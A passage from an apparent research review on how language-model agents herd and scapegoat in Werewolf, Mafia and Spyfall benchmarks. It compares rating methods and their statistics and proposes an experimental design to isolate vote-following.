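Patel's and Murphy's rankings use wins alone. In Murphy's game no elimination can even be wrongful, because nobody is guilty of anything.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues scored how precisely the models identified opponents and how successfully they voted, and found that neither score separated good models from bad ones. Precision was about 0.65 and voting success was close to 1 for every model. They attribute this to herding, saying that players settle on a target during the discussion to avoid revealing what they know, so the final vote "largely reflects group conformity rather than private deductive accuracy". That may be right, but models that read the same evidence equally well would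 also get similar scores. Players in these games also vote one after another, so they can copy each other's votes as well as statements.

Fu found that a model's influence rose with how central it was in the network of votes (a correlation of about 0.87). A player may be central because others copy it, or because it responds to the same clues as they do. Models that were better at detecting the impostor tended to get better results, but that correlation (0.61) could be due to chance.

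Foaster describes how each model plays, and calls one episode a "scapegoat gambit". Liam, a werewolf running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggested that the player whom the Witch had saved overnight should come forward. Oscar, Diana and Mona all pointed out that this would help the werewolves. Liam's partner, Grace, replied that the three were a "suspicious bloc" because they had made the same point almost word for word, and proposed voting for Mona. The mayor, a villager, agreed, and the group eliminated Mona, who was the seer.

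Grace's argument was bad because the game had only two werewolves, so the three accusers could not all have been werewolves. They agreed because they had all heard Liam's suggestion. The villagers mistook agreement based on evidence for a conspiracy, and an innocent player was eliminated as a result.

In one of Murphy's published game logs, two players had agreed to treat complaints about alliances as a warning sign, and they used nearly the same phrases in their public speeches. A third player pointed out the matching language and correctly said the two were coordinating. Three of the five remaining players then voted the third player out, each citing the complaint as a reason.

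Neither case gives a rate for any model, but Foaster records how players intend to vote before and after each message, so a rate could be calculated.

### Measures of agreement

A few smaller comparisons measure agreement more directly. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) uses a five-player game in which everyone except a spy shares a secret. It measures how united the four non-spies are by the entropy of their votes:

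H = −(the sum, over all players, of p × log₂ p)

where p is the share of the non-spies' votes that a player receives. If all four name the same player, H is 0. If they split evenly between two players, H is 1, and if each names a different player, H is 2. The study also reports that Gemini models are better at detecting spies, but low entropy alone could not establish this, because four players who agree on the wrong person also score 0.

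*SocialGym* compares what models do when a vote they have called for loses support. In Survivor and Dead Last, players who called for a vote against someone cast their next vote against that player 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When weak models departed from their own call, they tended to vote against a player nobody had named. Strong models switched to another player's call once their own had lost support. Counting how often models join others could therefore make strong models seem more prone to herding, when they may only be avoiding a wasted vote.

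Voting on one's own suspicions is not always better. In Mittal's Jester games, the model whose votes followed its suspicions most closely also voted for the Jester more often than any other model when playing as a werewolf, which loses the werewolves the game.

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* measures models' tendency to go along with others outside the game, using a questionnaire about situations such as negotiation and marketing. Each model is placed on a scale from compliant to persuasive. In Werewolf games with randomly assigned roles, the compliant and moderately compliant models won 54% to 57% of the time, and the moderately persuasive ones won 40% to 51%. The compliant models also identified other players' roles more accurately.

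The questionnaire probably measures something other than a tendency to herd in the game, such as a polite and accommodating manner, which would make this result less surprising. The evidence is also thin, because each win rate comes from 72 games, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the models differ in general ability as well as in manner.

### How the ratings work

The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns the difference between two ratings into an expected share of wins:

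A's expected share = 1/(1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Patel puts GPT-6 Astra about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6. Astra should therefore win 10^(430/400) = 11.9 games for every one it loses, or 92% of the games between them (11.9/12.9). The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula but fits all the ratings together to the full set of results, while the original Elo method updates them after each game.

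Such gaps are very uncertain when samples are small. If one model wins 23 of 25 games against another, which is also 92%, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from 75% to 98%. That corresponds to a gap of 190 to 660 points. Games against other opponents narrow the range, provided the model is about equally strong against all of them.

A single rating also combines two different skills, because each model plays both sides. Foaster therefore gives separate ratings for werewolves and villagers. As a werewolf, GPT-5 is rated 1508 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1103. Werewolves don't play against each other, so the 405-point gap compares how the two models would do against the same villagers. On the usual scale, GPT-5's odds of winning would be about ten times Flash's.

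Murphy's game has seven competitors and one winner, which calls for a Plackett–Luce model. Each model i has a skill λᵢ, and its probability of winning is

λᵢ/(the sum of the skills of all seven players)

GPT-5.5 has an estimated skill of 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97). Against six opponents with a skill of 1, it would win 5.64/11.64 = 48% of games, compared with 14% if all seven players had equal skill. If GPT-5.2, with a skill of 3.10, replaced one of the six, GPT-5.5's chance would fall to 41%. With only two players, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

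The model assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Murphy acknowledges that voters' preference for finalists from their own model's company casts doubt on this.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a more elaborate method because the roles in Werewolf are so unequal. They imagine a contest in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a role. Each of the first two wants their model to have the higher win rate in that role, and the third wants the difference to be as large as possible. The solution, called a correlated equilibrium, assigns a probability to each match-up so that none of the three would gain by departing from it. A model's rating is its average win-rate advantage when opponents and roles are drawn with these probabilities, so roles that separate the models well count for more.

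These ratings run from 0.10% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to −6.78% for GPT-5 mini. Ordinary Elo ratings put the eight models in the same order, with a gap of 151 points between first and last, which gives the top model an expected score of 70% against the bottom one. The gap is much smaller than Patel's 430 points, partly because a model in one of eight seats has less influence on the result than one that plays a whole team. The two benchmarks also use different games and models.

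Even this ranking needed a lot of games. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 games from their data, the samples contained about two cycles on average (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), while the full set of 31,472 games contained none.

### Equal win rates, unequal herding

None of these ratings shows how a team arrived at its votes. Suppose towns made up of Model P and towns made up of Model Q each play 100 second days of Mafia, when there is already a voting record to study. Before each discussion, the players fill in private ballots. If these had counted, both models' towns would have eliminated a mafia member 30 times. After the discussion, both do so 36 times:

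| Effect of the discussion on the target | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 40 |
| From an innocent player to a mafia member | 7 | 21 |
| From a mafia member to an innocent player | 1 | 15 |
| From one innocent player to another | 2 | 24 |

If the two models do equally well on all other days, they will win equally often and get the same rating. But discussion overturned the private choice of Q's towns in 60 cases, and in 15 of those the town spared a mafia member it had privately chosen. A town that kept Q's 21 improvements without the 15 losses would hit the mafia 51 times.

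Good arguments may have caused many of the changes, so the table doesn't prove that Q herds. Unlike win rates, though, it does show where to look for herding.

Models with equal win rates can also differ in scapegoating. Both models' towns eliminated an innocent player 64 times. If speaking order made no difference, then with 14 players alive, the eliminated player should have been the day's first speaker about five times. If this happened five times for P and 12 times for Q, innocent first speakers would be at much greater risk in Q's towns, even though both models lose equally often.

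### What else could explain a difference

A werewolf may join a majority as cover. In one of Foaster's games, a werewolf running on Gemini 2.5 Flash voted against its doomed partner because this "aligns me with the perceived majority". Foaster describes the model as a crowd-follower, but bases this on its play as a werewolf, where following the crowd is often sensible. The model may behave differently as a villager.

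In the questionnaire study, the werewolves' win rate also depended on which model played which role, ranging from 10% to 45% across six line-ups. It was highest in two line-ups where the werewolves were compliant models and lowest in two where they were persuasive ones. Each line-up played only 20 games, so the range is from two wins to nine.

**Speaking order and other rules.** Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested four sets of rules over 500 games each, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview playing every role. Villages won 73.4% of games under the standard rules and 56.7% under the final ones. The largest drop, from 72.4% to 60.6%, came when speaking and voting began to follow a fixed order instead of starting with a random player, and tied votes no longer eliminated anyone. Because both rules changed at once, their separate effects are unknown. Fu randomised the speaking order and found that speaking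 in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chances by only 1.1 percentage points.

A model's results depend on the other players. In one series, Huang and Xiao had Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, play the mafia against a town of Claude Haiku 4.5. The town won 22 percentage points fewer games than against a Haiku mafia (95% interval 2 to 42), although the town's model was the same. The series had only 30 games, but the problem is general. A model tested against skilful liars will eliminate more innocent players than it would against clumsy ones.

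Patel's and Foaster's results describe how a model behaves among copies of itself, while Murphy's describe how it behaves among other models, because the same model never appears twice in Murphy's games. A model could herd in one setting but not in the other, so results from one do not predict results from the other.

**Prompts and settings.** *Game Arena* prompts players to put the team's victory above their own survival, which could make them more willing to disagree with the majority. Foaster has players choose whether to attack, defend or analyse before they speak, and lets defenders speak first. Sampling settings, which control how random a model's replies are, seem to matter less. In pilot runs for *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, changing the setting within a moderate range didn't significantly affect win rates, though it might affect how often an agent changes its vote.

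Models' training data probably includes a lot of writing about Werewolf, including advice about whom to suspect. If that advice treats quiet players as suspicious, a model may suspect them even in games where silence isn't evidence of guilt. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues checked for a similar problem in chess, where all the models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. They started games from 20 different openings, and the models' ranking hardly changed. A similar test for Werewolf would be to rename the roles, change a rule, and see whether the model still suspects the same kinds of player.

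### People and models at Werewolf

Most of these problems affect the comparison between people and models in *The Werewolf Among Us* (Jonnalagadda and Jones, 2025). The paper compares 163 recorded games between people with 19 games between models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. Villagers won 57.9% of the models' games and 37.4% of the people's.

The difference could easily be due to chance. The models won 11 of 19 games, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 77%, a range that includes the human figure. Having fewer games makes this interval wider, although Jonnalagadda and Jones write that it makes it narrower.

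The games also differed. The people played versions with one round of discussion and no eliminations during play, and some of their games were Avalon. The models played ordinary Werewolf over several days, with eight or ten players.

The voting patterns are more relevant to herding. In the models' games, the leading candidate usually received 25% to 85% of the votes in a round. Votes in people's games varied more, from unanimous to completely scattered. The rules may account for some of this difference, since groups that meet for several days have more evidence to agree on.

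People who talked more received more votes, while the models showed little or no such pattern. This could mean that people are biased against talkative players, or that players talk more after someone accuses them.

In the questionnaire study, one person played each game with seven models. The person's side won seven of ten games when the person played for the village and eight of ten when the person was a werewolf. On the questionnaire, people scored closer to the compliant end than the models did. Only 12 people qualified for the games, and the results don't show whether they followed the majority more or less than the models did.

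### A design that would isolate the behaviour

A better comparison would combine methods that researchers have mostly used separately. The design proposed below, which is not a published experiment, needs two parts because a single agent can show herd behaviour, but scapegoating, as defined here, takes a group.

The first part changes the model in one seat and keeps everything else the same:

1. Draw a few hundred role assignments for 16 players, three of them mafia, and have copies of one reference model play the first day. Save each game at the start of the second day.
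2. Choose one surviving town player in each saved game. Continue the game once with each of the models under comparison in that seat, using the same prompt and the same public record.
3. Give the players neutral names, assigned afresh for each game, and shuffle the speaking order and the list of candidates.
4. Before anyone speaks, ask the agent in the chosen seat privately whom it would vote for. Keep the question and answer out of its memory.
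5. Hold the discussion and have everyone vote simultaneously.
6. As a control, have the same agent reconsider its private choice without any discussion.

Starting on the second day matters because a private ballot before the first discussion would be a guess. The saved games also give every model the same starting evidence.

The measure of herding uses the days when the agent's private choice differs from the player whom the others accuse most. Suppose one model switches its vote to the most-accused player on 40% of these days after the discussion, but on only 10% when it reconsiders alone. The discussion then accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. To see how much of this comes from the arguments, researchers could repeat the day with statements that name a suspect but give no reasons. A model that switches nearly as often without reasons is mostly following the number of accusers.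 Private rankings of all the players would help identify tactical votes.

The discussions won't stay identical, because the other players respond to what the tested model says. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues faced the same problem in poker. They had each pair of models play the same 10,000 deals twice, with the seats and cards swapped, but the hands still developed differently, so the method reduced the influence of luck without removing it. In Mafia, researchers could also give every model the same recorded discussion and ask only for its vote, but this would no longer test what the model would have said.

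The intervals should come from resampling whole games, as in Huang and Xiao's analysis, with all the continuations of one saved game kept together.

In the second part, all 16 players run on the same model, because changing the model in one seat has little influence on whom the group eliminates. The players speak in random order, and the researchers count how often the group eliminates the first speaker on the first day. The expected rate is 6.25% if speaking order makes no difference, and about 10.4% if the effect is as large as in Huang and Xiao's turn-taking games.

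The number of votes needed to detect such a difference is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))²/(p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the rate without any effect and p₁ is the rate to be detected. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p₀ = 0.0625 and p₁ = 0.104, this gives

(0.474 + 0.256)²/0.0415² ≈ 310

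A test of one model therefore needs about 310 first-day votes, each from a different game. Comparing two models takes more votes, because both rates are uncertain. If one model eliminates the first speaker 10.4% of the time and the other 6.25%, telling them apart requires about 700 games per model. If the second model's rate is 8.3%, the comparison requires about 3,000 games per model.

Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games, or roughly $52 per game. At that price, 700 games would cost about $36,000 per model. The first-speaker test would cost much less per game because researchers could stop each game after the first vote.

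Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have published complete records of their Werewolf games, which may already contain some of the data needed. If all eight models played equally often, the records should include about 27,000 first-day ballots per model. Researchers could check how often each model voted for the first speaker, allowing for correlation between ballots in the same game. Because the voting order rotates, they could also compare how often a model votes with the eventual majority when it votes first and when it votes last. A large difference would suggest that the model follows earlier ballots, though a player who votes last also has more reason to avoid wasting its vote.
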